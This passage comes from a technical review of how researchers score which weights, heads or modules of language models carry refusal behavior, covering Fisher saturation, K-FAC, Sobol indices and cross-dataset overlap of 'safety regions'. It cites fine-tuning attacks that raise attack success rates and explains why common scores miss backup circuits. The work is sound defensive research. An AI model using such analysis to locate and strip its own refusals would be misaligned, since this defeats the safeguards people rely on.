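At p = 0.99, the empirical version is about a hundred times smaller than the Fisher score, because 99 percent of the Fisher score comes from the rare compliant answers, which are absent from refusal-only data.

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading because the labels don't come from the model's distribution, so it is not a sample estimate of the Fisher. The two converge only if the model can reproduce the process that generated the data and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, and then the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the true curvature generally doesn't. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, derive the same effect for image classifiers and attribute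 the weak results of elastic weight consolidation to it.

A small change does affect a firm refusal less, so the score is arguably correct. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, accepts this but points out that later training can still destroy a behavior that the model currently performs well. A defender wants to keep the firm refusals too, and they may be firm because the requests are the most dangerous.

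### A case of apparent flatness

Saturation may change the interpretation of a result published by Guo and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then computed the empirical Fisher separately for each matrix, using 100 inputs from the same dataset. Over most of the network, the largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction) was roughly a hundred times lower than before the training. They conclude that alignment makes the safety geometry flatter.

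But a rise in refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce the empirical Fisher by a factor of a hundred even with no change in how refusal depends on the weights. Training on the same data used for scoring should produce such a rise. The models' behavior also fits poorly with the idea that the extra training made refusal more robust. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the extra-trained model's attack success rate from 0 to 59.6 percent, not very far below the 75.4 percent that the original model reached.

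After the harmless fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's final MLP matrix but kept falling in the middle layers. A change in the model's confidence can't by itself explain these opposite trends, because it affects the gradients of every layer.

### Choosing prompts and answers

Because of saturation, the scoring prompts do not count equally. If a model refuses 99 prompts with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.5, and all 100 are equally sensitive to the weights, that one prompt supplies 20 percent of the Fisher score and 96 percent of the empirical version. In the empirical version, a prompt refused with probability 0.01 would outweigh nearly 10,000 prompts refused with probability 0.99. Wiest saw this effect in a small two-class network after flipping 5 percent of the training labels. The mislabeled examples made up 78 percent of the empirical Fisher's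 diagonal total. A harmless request wrongly paired with a refusal could distort a safety score in the same way.

A list of prompts therefore doesn't fully describe the scoring data, because the refusal probabilities matter as much. A researcher who wants a score for firm refusals should compute it separately on prompts the model firmly refuses, or rescale each prompt's contribution before averaging. Rescaling has had mixed results so far. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the output, which improved final accuracy on an image benchmark by 2.0 percentage points but made no clear difference on language tasks. Liu and Chang flip the sign of the model's raw output scores before computing the gradients, so that confident answers count heavily. In Wiest's tests on a 3-billion-parameter language model, this performed the same as the ordinary method.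 No published work has tested either method on refusal.

Kunstner and colleagues recommend estimating the Fisher information from one answer per prompt, drawn from the model, which takes no more compute than using the label. But when the model refuses firmly, the estimate depends on compliant answers that are rarely drawn. With 128 prompts and a 0.99 probability of refusal on each, there is a 28 percent chance of drawing no compliant answers, and the estimate is then identical to the empirical Fisher. When a few outcomes cover most of the probability, it is better to compute the gradient for each outcome and weight its contribution by the outcome's probability.

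Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much such decisions matter. He trained an image classifier on five tasks in a row, using elastic weight consolidation to preserve performance on the earlier ones, and computed the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix in five ways.

| How the diagonal was computed | Final accuracy, percent |
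|---|---|
| Every possible label, weighted by its probability | 84.9 |
| The same, on only 500 examples | 84.6 |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8 |
| The label in the data (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 |
| The label in the data, with gradients summed over a batch before squaring | 83.4 |
| No protection | 69.5 |

The methods differ little compared with the gain from using any of them, and with standard errors of about 0.7 points, the differences are suggestive at best. On an easier benchmark, all five did about equally well. A more robust finding is that the best penalty strength differed by orders of magnitude between methods, so a setting copied from another paper can fail if that paper computed the Fisher differently. Van de Ven suspects that the batched version is the most common in continual learning, because popular software libraries use it. This version sums gradients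 before squaring them, so opposite gradients can cancel, as they can in first-order scores that average before taking the absolute value.

Final accuracy is also a weak test of whether two Fisher diagonals give the same ranking, because both could protect a classifier equally well while ranking different weights highest. Van de Ven did not compare the rankings.

### Cheaper ways to keep some cross-terms

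Several approximations fall between the diagonal and the full matrix. Block approximations keep the cross-terms within a layer or matrix and set those between blocks to zero. The block for a single large matrix is still enormous, so researchers often compress it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). At one token, the gradient for weight Wᵢⱼ is xⱼdᵢ, the input times the sensitivity of the loss to output i. K-FAC averages the products of inputs and the products of sensitivities separately, then multiplies the averages. This replaces 280 trillion entries with about 34 million, but it ignores any tendency of particular inputs to occur together with large sensitivities.

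K-FAC ranks single weights within a row in exactly the same order as the Wanda score, which requires no gradients. K-FAC's diagonal entry for Wᵢⱼ is the average of xⱼ² times the average of dᵢ², so the predicted increase in loss from deleting the weight is proportional to Wᵢⱼ² times both averages. The dᵢ factor is constant within a row, and the remaining product is proportional to the square of the Wanda score. K-FAC's advantage over Wanda lies in its cross-terms and in comparisons between rows.

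A correction called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. Hong and colleagues found that it corrects the largest error in K-FAC, and that better approximations identified influential training examples more accurately. They tested small networks that classified images of digits, and they used the inverse of the matrix, as most work on K-FAC does. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) cites evidence that the inverse Fisher is close to block-diagonal even where the Fisher itself is not. This is a common argument for approximating the matrix with blocks, but it doesn't apply to importance scores, because they use the Fisher itself.

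Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, keep the terms between layers by approximating the empirical Fisher as a sum of a few K-FAC-like products plus the exact diagonal. On a network with 8,000 weights, where they could compute the true second derivatives of the loss, their best version reproduced 42 percent of the matrix's squared size. This check isn't possible on a large language model, so they tested four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters indirectly. The layer types with high values were generally those where rounding or deleting weights most damaged the prediction of ordinary text, and large terms between layers pointed to pairs that were especially fragile when altered together. These results are encouraging evidence about layers and general language ability, but they don't test individual weights or refusal.

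Low-rank approximations keep only the few directions with the most curvature, but along those directions they keep all the cross-terms within the part of the model they cover. In an image generator that removes noise step by step, Wang and colleagues found that a single direction approximated the full matrix better than the diagonal did at medium and high noise levels. Low-rank approximations may also suit refusal. In the original Llama model of Guo and colleagues, the top direction in each block held 49 percent of the curvature in the leading 64 directions for refusals, compared with 27 percent for science questions. Some of this concentration may come from the scoring data rather than from the way the model stores safety. A matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 directions with any curvature, however many weights it covers. Refusals also resemble one another far more than answers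 to science questions do, and similar answers tend to have similar gradients.

Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This approximately preserves dot products between gradients, and therefore the combined effect of many weights, including weights in different layers if the projection covers the whole gradient. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) warns that preserving dot products alone doesn't guarantee accuracy for quantities that involve the inverse Fisher. Projection is better suited to estimating the effect of a known weight change, which needs only dot products. But each entry of the projected gradient mixes contributions from many weights, so the method cannot by itself rank individual weights or select a set to freeze.

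## Global scores from variance

Deleting weights one at a time can't reveal a backup, and there are too many combinations of weights to test them all. Variance-based scoring avoids both problems by randomly changing all the weights at once. A researcher picks a range of values for each weight, draws many complete sets of weights from those ranges, and measures the behavior of each resulting model. A weight's score is the share of the variation in the results that comes from it.

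The wider field is called global sensitivity analysis, and engineers apply it mainly to simulations with far fewer inputs than a language model has weights. Even among modeling papers that included a sensitivity analysis in 2014, only 4% used a global method and most varied one input at a time, according to a survey cited in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017).

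### Splitting up the variance

Let f(x₁, …, xₖ) be the behavior as a function of k weights, for example the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved that such a function splits into parts of increasing size:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)

Here f₀ is the average of f over all the sampled weights. The term fᵢ is how far the average moves from f₀ once xᵢ is known. The term fᵢⱼ is what knowing both xᵢ and xⱼ adds beyond their separate effects, and terms for larger groups of weights follow the same pattern. If the weights vary independently, these terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Dividing each variance by that total gives the Sobol indices, which sum to 1.

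The first-order index Sᵢ is the share that belongs to fᵢ alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Saltelli and colleagues translate it as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ could be fixed. Computing the rest of the decomposition quickly becomes hopeless, because k weights give 2ᵏ − 1 indices, or 1,023 for ten weights. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, therefore proposed a single number that collects every term in which a weight takes part. This is the total index:

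Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all weights except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

With three weights, T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃. In general, Tᵢ is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if every other weight were fixed and only xᵢ varied. The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the fraction due to interactions between xᵢ and other weights. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every weight in it.

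*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) shows that both indices also work for groups of weights. The total index of a group equals 1 minus the index of all the weights outside it, including their interactions with each other. If a defender freezes some weights while the others keep varying, the variance that remains on average is the total index of the free weights. So a defender should look at the scores of the weights outside the safety region, whereas current practice ranks the ones inside it.

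Sensitivity analysts usually simplify a model by freezing its unimportant inputs, and Sobol′ gives a guarantee for that case. If a group of inputs has a total index of 0.01, freezing it at a random point gives at least an even chance that the squared error stays below 3 percent of the variance. There is no comparable guarantee for freezing the important weights at their trained values.

### The toy circuits, switched on and off

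Suppose each weight in the toy circuits is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Chain, R = ab, refuses only when both weights are 1, so its average is 1/4. The average is 1/2 when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0, so the effect of a alone is +1/4 or −1/4, with a variance of 1/16. The effect of b alone has the same variance. The remainder, which is the interaction, is also +1/4 or −1/4, with a variance of 1/16. These three variances add up to the full variance of 3/16, so each accounts for a third of it.

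| Circuit | Settings that refuse | Each first-order index | Interaction | Each total index | Variance left after freezing a at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 3 of 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Chain, R = ab | 1 of 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Bypass, R = a(1 − c) | 1 of 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |

The total index improves on the local scores. It is 2/3 for each route in backup, where every gradient-based score was 0. It is also 2/3 for the suppressing weight c in bypass, where the SNIP and Wanda scores were 0.

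The drawback is that all three circuits have the same indices. In each circuit, three of the four settings give one answer and the fourth gives the other, and the indices depend only on that pattern. The interaction terms of backup and chain have opposite signs, but squaring removes the difference.

As the last column of the table shows, freezing the weight a at its trained value of 1 makes refusal certain in backup. In chain, b can still switch refusal off, and the variance rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Saltelli and colleagues note that fixing an input at one particular value can raise the variance, although it cannot do so on average over all the input's values. Since both circuits have the same pair of scores, a defender can't tell from the scores whether freezing a would protect refusal fully or not at all.

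First-order indices also shrink quickly as circuits grow. In a chain of ten weights, one setting in 1,024 produces refusal. Each weight has a first-order index of about 0.001 and a total index of about 0.5. A researcher who computed only first-order indices would conclude that none of the ten matters much, although switching off any one of them ends refusal. A backup with ten routes has the same indices.

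### Estimating the indices with two matrices

Sobol′ calls the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and regards the algorithm for estimating them as the breakthrough. It needs only values of f, with no gradients and no formula for the model. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, a software package for this kind of analysis, describe the version that is now standard:

1. Draw N rows of 2k random values. The left half of the columns forms a matrix A and the right half a matrix B. Each row of A or B is one complete set of weights.
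2. For each weight i, copy A but take column i from B. Call the copy Aᵢ.
3. Load every row of A, of B and of each Aᵢ into the model in turn, and record f. This takes N(k + 2) evaluations.
4. For the total index, average [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² over the rows, halve it, and divide by the variance of f.
5. For the first-order index, average f(B) · [f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] over the rows and divide by the variance of f.

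Matching rows of A and Aᵢ differ only in weight i, so any difference in output is the effect of changing that weight at one random setting of the others. The average squared difference is halved because, for two independent draws of the same quantity, it equals twice the variance. Matching rows of B and Aᵢ share only weight i, so if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, weight i alone must be the cause.

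We can check this on the chain circuit. A fresh draw of a differs from the old one half the time, and the change affects R only if b is 1, which also happens half the time. The average squared difference is therefore 1/4. Half of that is 1/8, and dividing by the variance, 3/16, gives a total index of 2/3. For the first-order index, f(B) is nonzero only when both weights in B are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Aᵢ then also has a = 1, so its average output is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for A. Multiplying the difference of 1/4 by the 1/4 probability gives 1/16, and dividing by 3/16 gives 1/3.

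Puy and colleagues credit the formula in step 4 to Jansen (1999) and the one in step 5 to Saltelli and others (2010). There are many alternatives, some of which use more than two matrices. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that two matrices work better and that it helps to spend more of the evaluations on the most important inputs. Practitioners usually fill the matrices with quasi-random numbers, which cover the ranges more evenly than ordinary random numbers. Saltelli and colleagues warn that the coverage becomes less even from the first column to the last, which is a drawback when there are thousands of columns.

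### The range decides the answer

Nothing in the method says how far the weights should move, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Values of each weight | Interaction share, chain | Interaction share, backup | Standard deviation of R, chain | Standard deviation of R, backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, even odds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
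| Uniform from 0.9 to 1 | 0.05% | 1/7 | 0.039 | 0.002 |

Close to the trained weights, the effects of a and b in chain nearly add. Lowering both weights by 5 percent lowers refusal by 9.75 percent, compared with 10 percent if the effects were purely additive. A study on the range from 0.9 to 1 would correctly find that the weights act almost separately, but it would not show that either one can abolish refusal.

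Backup's interaction share is still 1/7 on the narrow range, so the indices can still distinguish the two circuits. But refusal in backup never falls below 0.99 on that range, so the total variance is close to zero. If the same model had other weights that affected refusal more strongly, both backup weights would score near zero. A table of Sobol indices is therefore hard to interpret unless it also includes the variance.

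On a very narrow range, where f is nearly linear, the first-order index of a weight becomes σᵢ²gᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²gⱼ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the weight over its range and gᵢ is its gradient. This ranks weights by |σᵢgᵢ|, which is the form of Qi and colleagues' ESI score. The ranking matches SNIP's if σᵢ is proportional to the weight's size, and the plain gradient's if all σᵢ are equal. The local scores are thus Sobol indices for ranges too small for interactions to appear. Sampling such a range would take more computation than calculating the gradient and give the same information, except where the gradients vanish, as in backup.

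Sobol′ describes global indices as a tool for studying a model over the whole box of possible inputs "rather then its specified solution" (sic). In safety work, the specified solution is the trained model, which is what people want to understand. The range of weight values therefore needs a justification from outside the method. For an attacker who can delete weights, the range might include only zero and the trained value. For fine-tuning, it should match how far fine-tuning moves the weights, which is usually not far.

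Work on "safety basins" suggests that the useful ranges may be limited. *AsFT* (2025), following earlier work by Peng and others, moves a model's weights along two random directions and defines the basin as the region around the trained weights where the attack success rate stays below a threshold. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model as safe inside the basin and unsafe outside it. If that is right, safety hardly varies deep inside the basin, so the indices estimated there will be mostly noise, and far outside it there may be little safety left to explain. The informative samples would therefore lie around the edge. Fine-tuning may also reach the edge sooner than random movement does, because it follows the gradient of its own loss.

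### Averaging gradients over weights

A cheaper global score uses gradients after all, but averages them over the sampled weights. For independent weights that are uniform from 0 to 1, the average squared derivative sets a ceiling on the total index:

Tᵢ ≤ E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / (π² Var(f))

For a range of width w, the right-hand side is multiplied by w². Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, credit this inequality to Sobol and Kucherenko and extend it to a large class of other distributions. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalizes it further by weighting the squared derivative differently across the range.

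In backup, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − b. It is zero at the trained weights, but its mean square over the range is 1/3. The resulting upper bound on the total index of a is 0.69, and the true value is 4/7, or about 0.57. The bound and the true value are the same in chain and bypass.

The Fisher score also averages squared gradients, but over prompts and answers with the weights fixed at their trained values, so it misses backup no matter how many prompts it uses. The derivative-based measure varies the weights, so it includes settings where one of the two routes is weakened and the other begins to matter.

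*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) recommends the ceiling as a quick way to screen for inputs that can safely be ignored. For ordinary simulations, it can save little computation. Lamboni and colleagues approximated derivatives by nudging one input at a time, and on a test function with 20 inputs this took 210,000 runs, about as many as one round of Sobol estimates. The method suits neural networks much better because one backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights. A thousand sampled sets of weights would need a thousand backward passes over the scoring data, whether the model had a thousand weights or 7 billion. This looks like the only practical way to get a global score for single weights in a large model. It requires a smooth measure of safety, such as the probability of a refusal, because a count of refusal phrases has no useful derivative.

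A low ceiling proves that a weight matters little over the chosen range, but a high ceiling is inconclusive. In the same test function, one input had a ceiling of 7.98 but a total index of only 0.165. Another ranked second of 20 by its ceiling and ninth by its total index. The inputs with almost no influence had ceilings close to zero. A defender could therefore use the ceiling to help decide which weights to leave free, but it is less suited to choosing which ones to freeze.

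### The cost for a network

The two-matrix estimator requires N(k + 2) evaluations, and each evaluation means loading a new set of weights and running the model on all the scoring data. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 attention modules and 32 MLPs. Treating each as a group gives k = 64, so with N = 1,000 the analysis takes 66,000 evaluations. With 128 prompts per evaluation, that is 8.4 million model runs, which is a lot of computation but feasible. Scoring the 7 billion weights individually would take about 7 trillion evaluations, which is infeasible.

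Most published uses of Sobol indices on neural networks avoid the problem by scoring inputs instead of parameters. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, ranked the eight medical measurements that a tiny network used to predict diabetes. They sampled up to 65,536 points, and they consider the method practically impossible for the larger networks used in computer vision.

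The largest attempts to score weights by variance use "given-data" estimators, which need no special matrices. The researcher draws N random sets of weights, records the N outputs, and then, for each weight, sorts the same outputs into bins by that weight's value. A weight matters if the outputs vary much less within its bins than overall. Its first-order index is 1 minus the ratio of the average within-bin variance to the overall variance. The number of model evaluations doesn't depend on the number of weights.

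Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, adapted the method to process samples in batches, so the full set never has to fit in memory. To find which weights an energy-saving analog chip should store most precisely, they varied the weights by the errors such hardware makes. They tested the method on two networks, one that detects bright spots in satellite images and one that sorts small photographs into ten classes.

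| | Satellite detector | Photo classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Sampled sets of weights | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Weights above the noise threshold | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their first-order indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

In both networks, a small share of the weights stood out, and 768 of the classifier's 1,205 standout weights were in a single early layer. The sums of the indices are less trustworthy, because a slightly more lenient threshold raised the detector's sum to 1.14, and true first-order indices can't add up to more than 1. In the classifier, the other 72 percent of the variance could come from interactions or from many weights too weak to detect, and first-order indices can't distinguish between the two. Portone and colleagues consider substantial interactions likely. They have not yet checked how much storing the selected weights precisely would stabilize the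 output.

They left out total indices because their estimator would need far more samples to compute them, and because the two-matrix design requires setting each weight to a chosen value, which the hardware doesn't allow. A researcher with an open language model can set the weights freely, so the only remaining obstacle is the number of samples.

Even first-order indices require many samples. They sum to at most 1, so the average over 7 billion weights can't exceed about 0.00000000014. The noise threshold was 0.00005 with 750,000 samples, and it is inversely proportional to the number of samples. If that relationship held for a language model, detecting an average weight would take about 250 billion samples. A few dominant weights would need far fewer samples to detect, but the weights in a long chain or a large backup would not.

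### Swapping activations instead of weights

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed variance-based indices of how much a language model's weights, heads or layers contribute to refusal or any other safety behavior.

Zhou and colleagues score attention heads for safety with a measure called Ships. According to Yu and colleagues, Ships measures the drop in the probability of refusal when one head is removed and the others stay as trained, counts any rise as zero, and averages over harmful prompts. Both routes in backup would score zero, as would the suppressing weight in bypass, which is already off. A companion algorithm, Sahara, builds a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that helps most. It can detect some joint effects, but in a backup circuit removing either head alone has no effect, so the algorithm has no basis for picking either one first.

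In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply a Sobol-style index to the components of two small language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each prompt, they keep the weights fixed and replace the output of one attention module or MLP with the output that the same component produced on another prompt. They then measure the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. The index is the average squared change divided by twice the variance of that preference across prompts, which is the total-index formula of the two-matrix method. They compute a second index by setting the component's output to zero instead.

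The tasks were recalling facts, working out which person a sentence refers to, and continuing repeated patterns. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranked 1st of 24 components by swapping. Three standard scores ranked it much lower, at 9th (deletion), 11th (direct contribution to the output) and 13th (a gradient approximation). For example, on a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech, replacing that MLP's output with its output from a prompt about a carnival in Cologne moved the correct answer from 1st to 95th place among the model's predictions.

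Swapping had 2.3 times the effect of deletion for this component. Guo, Du and Chen conclude that it carries content, so the wrong content does more damage than no content. When they repeated the GPT-2 small analysis with three random seeds, the top three places on factual recall were the same. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an early attention module ranked first. On the task about people, a late attention module ranked first instead, and deleting the first MLP did more harm than swapping it. They also tested the model with only the two top-ranked components for factual recall, zeroing the other 22. It still answered correctly 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent when they kept the two components that the deletion score ranked highest.

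This is good evidence that deletion can badly underrate a component. It is unknown whether anything similar happens with refusal, but it would be simple to test, for instance by giving a harmful prompt the activations of a harmless one. The result also concerns variation across prompts in a model with fixed weights, so it provides little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning. The theory also requires activations in different components to be independent, and they are far from it. The paper bounds the resulting error and discards any component whose index exceeds 1, which a true total index cannot do, though no component exceeded 1 on factual recall.

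### Objections to sampling weights

Weights aren't independent either, because training adjusts them to one another. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so a weight's value means little on its own. If a researcher draws the weights independently anyway, the decomposition is mathematically sound but describes networks that training would never produce. If the draws keep the dependence, the weights' contributions overlap, and there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance among them.

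Shapley effects are the usual way to handle the overlap. They use a game theory rule for dividing a joint gain. A weight's Shapley effect is the additional share of the variance it explains when the weights are revealed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The effects are never negative and always sum to 1, even when the weights are dependent. In the toy circuits with independent weights, each weight gets its own third plus half of the interaction, or 1/2. This division is fair, but it is again the same for backup and chain. When weights are dependent, one that does nothing can also get a share because it is correlated with one that does something. With more than a modest number of groups, there are too many orders to compute the effects exactly.

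A more practical worry is that with wide ranges, nearly every sampled network is too broken to form a sentence, let alone a refusal. The ten-weight chain shows a mild version of this problem. With N = 1,000, matrix A would contain about one network that refuses, and every estimate would depend on that network. In a real model, the variance would mostly reflect which weights are needed to produce coherent language. Narrow ranges avoid this but give scores closer to the local ones. Intermediate ranges may be wide enough to expose a backup and narrow enough to leave a working model, but nobody has shown that such ranges exist for refusal.

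Variance is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose one weight moves the attack success rate up or down by 1 point with even odds, while another adds 50 points in one draw out of 10,000. Their variances are 1 and about 0.25, so the harmless weight scores four times as high as the dangerous one. Puy and colleagues list skewed and multi-peaked outputs as a known weakness of the method, and refusal may well produce such outputs because it tends to be all or nothing. A researcher can define f as whether the attack success rate exceeds, say, 10 percent, so that the harmless weight contributes no variance, but a thousand draws would probably still miss the rare event.

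One design would meet several of these objections, though nobody seems to have tried it on safety. It uses a model's weights from before and after a fine-tuning run that damaged its refusals. For each of the model's 64 attention and MLP modules, a coin flip decides whether to use the original or the fine-tuned weights, and the experimenter measures the refusal rate of the resulting mixture. The coin flips are independent, and no module's weights change more than they did in fine-tuning. Zong and colleagues tested one such mixture by putting safety-trained MLPs into a model without safety training, and it still worked well enough to refuse some requests and answer others. The full analysis would take the 66,000 evaluations above. It would show which modules accounted for the damage in that run and how much of the damage depended on combinations of modules, but a different fine-tuning dataset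 could give different indices.

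## Whether scores repeat across inputs, datasets and seeds

Most published safety regions come from a single set of scoring data. Before freezing or editing such a region, a researcher can recompute the scores under different conditions and check whether the same weights score highest. There are four ways to do this, and a failure means something different in each.

- New prompts from the same source show whether the scoring data are large enough. If 128 prompts give one region and another 128 give a different one, the score is noisy, and more prompts should help.
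- A different dataset or category of harm shows whether the region has to do with refusal in general. More prompts won't cure a failure here, because the score may be measuring something real but specific to drugs, say, or to one dataset's phrasing.
- Another language or prompt style keeps the harmful intent and changes the words. A region that survives this probably responds to what the user wants.
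- A new random seed can affect the choice of prompts, the scoring or the safety training. SNIP and Wanda scores on fixed text involve no randomness, but ESI and many Fisher scores use answers drawn from the model. Changing the seed of the safety training shows whether two models trained the same way keep refusal in the same place. A defender who wants to lock one finished model can ignore that, but a general explanation of safety training can't.

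### Four methods on ten datasets

Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They tested whether different safety datasets, even ones about different kinds of harm, lead to the same safety region, a criterion they call convergent identifiability. They measured this by the overlap (IoU) of ten regions, where 1 is ideal. Their other two criteria are reliability, which requires that changing the region changes how the model handles harmful requests, and locality, which requires that the change leaves other abilities alone.

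They tested four methods. The first scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda, as Wei and colleagues did. SafeNeuron scores each row or column of a matrix by how much removing it changes the model's internal representation, then selects those that rank highly for every harmful query in the scoring data. NLSR, the repair method by Yi and colleagues, trains LoRA adapters for safety and selects their largest entries. SafeLayer looks for a set of consecutive middle layers.

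Li and colleagues ran the three methods that produce scores on the dataset from the original paper and on nine samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions with answers. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They then repeated the comparison after subtracting the utility region from each safety region.

| Method | What it selects | Models | Overlap of ten regions | After removing the utility region |
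|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | Llama-2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | The same four | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter entries | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find dataset-specific patterns rather than universal safety mechanisms. They leave open whether no well-defined safety region exists or current methods can't find it.

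The ranges for SNIP and Wanda are mostly due to the choice of cutoff. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the SNIP overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1 percent of weights to 0.42 for the top 9 percent, and Wanda's rose from 0.57 to 0.72. The highest-scoring weights repeat less well than the wider group that includes them, so a stricter cutoff does not isolate a small, stable core.

Wanda's rankings overlap more across datasets than SNIP's, largely because its scores depend less on the data. Both scores use weight sizes, which are the same for every dataset. Wanda combines them with input sizes, which change little, while SNIP uses gradients, which depend much more on the particular prompts and answers. Ranking weights by size alone would give a perfect overlap of 1 but contain no information about safety, so a very stable ranking can still be wrong.

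The NLSR result is the worst in the table and the hardest to interpret, because each dataset involves a new training run. Doubling a column of B while halving the matching row of A leaves LoRA's product BA unchanged, so two runs could learn the same change to the model but differ in which entries of A and B are large. This is a reason to distrust entry-by-entry comparisons of adapters in general, but it doesn't explain why the overlap was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.39 and 0.45 for the other two models.

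### What an overlap of 0.29 means

When the overlap across ten datasets is 0.29, the share of each region's weights that is common to all ten could be anywhere from 31 to 80 percent, not 29 percent.

Suppose the ten regions each have size 1 and their intersection has size c. The size of their union then depends on how the remaining weights overlap.

- If no two regions share any weights outside the common core, the union is c + 10(1 − c). Setting c divided by this union equal to 0.29 gives c = 0.80.
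- If every weight outside the core belongs to nine of the ten regions, the union is only c + 10(1 − c)/9, and c comes to 0.31.

So the ten-way overlap alone can't show that there is no common core. Two regions usually overlap much more than all ten do, and the same kind of counting gives a minimum for the average overlap between pairs.

| Ten-way overlap | Example | Share of each region common to all ten | Lowest possible average overlap of two regions |
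|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | NLSR, Mistral-7B | 1–9% | 0.05 |
| 0.29 | SNIP, top 1%, Llama-2-7B | 31–80% | 0.50 |
| 0.42 | SNIP, top 9%, Llama-2-7B | 45–88% | 0.62 |
| 0.57 | Wanda, top 1%, Llama-2-7B | 60–93% | 0.73 |
| 0.72 | Wanda, top 9%, Llama-2-7B | 74–96% | 0.83 |

A ten-way overlap is a harsh measure because it excludes any weight that is missing from even one dataset's region. If each region contained a random 88 percent of a fixed pool of safety weights, only about 28 percent of the pool (0.88^10) would be expected to appear in all ten. Yet any two regions would share about 88 percent of their weights, which most people would call fairly stable. Nobody knows whether SNIP's errors follow this pattern. Counting how many weights appear in all ten regions, in nine, in eight and so on would show whether they do, and would be more useful than the ten-way overlap itself.

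The overlap is also far above chance. Ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have an expected overlap of about 1 in 10^19. For ten random selections of 20 percent, NLSR's cutoff, it would be about 1 in 9 million, so even the overlap of 0.01 on Mistral isn't due to chance.

Random sets are an easy standard to beat, though, because scores based on weight size alone would beat them. The utility region is a better comparison. When Wei and colleagues subtracted the utility region from the safety region, with both cutoffs at 5 percent, 2.41 percent of weights remained, which means the two regions overlap by roughly a third. At the same cutoff and on the same model, Li and colleagues' ten-way SNIP overlap of 0.36 implies that two safety regions overlap by at least 0.57 on average, and Wanda's figure is higher. The comparison mixes two experiments, but it suggests that safety regions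 from different datasets resemble each other clearly more than they resemble a utility region, so the scores pick up something about safety that carries over between datasets.

However, many of the neurons and weights that score highly on every safety dataset also score highly on ordinary instructions, so they are not specific to safety. Removing the same utility region from all ten safety regions lowers their overlap only if it removes a larger share of their intersection than of their union. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-chat, the fall from 0.62 to 0.16 means the utility region contained at least 88 percent of the neurons common to all ten safety regions. The same calculation for single weights in that model, with both cutoffs at 5 percent, gives at least 47 percent for SNIP and 73 percent for Wanda.

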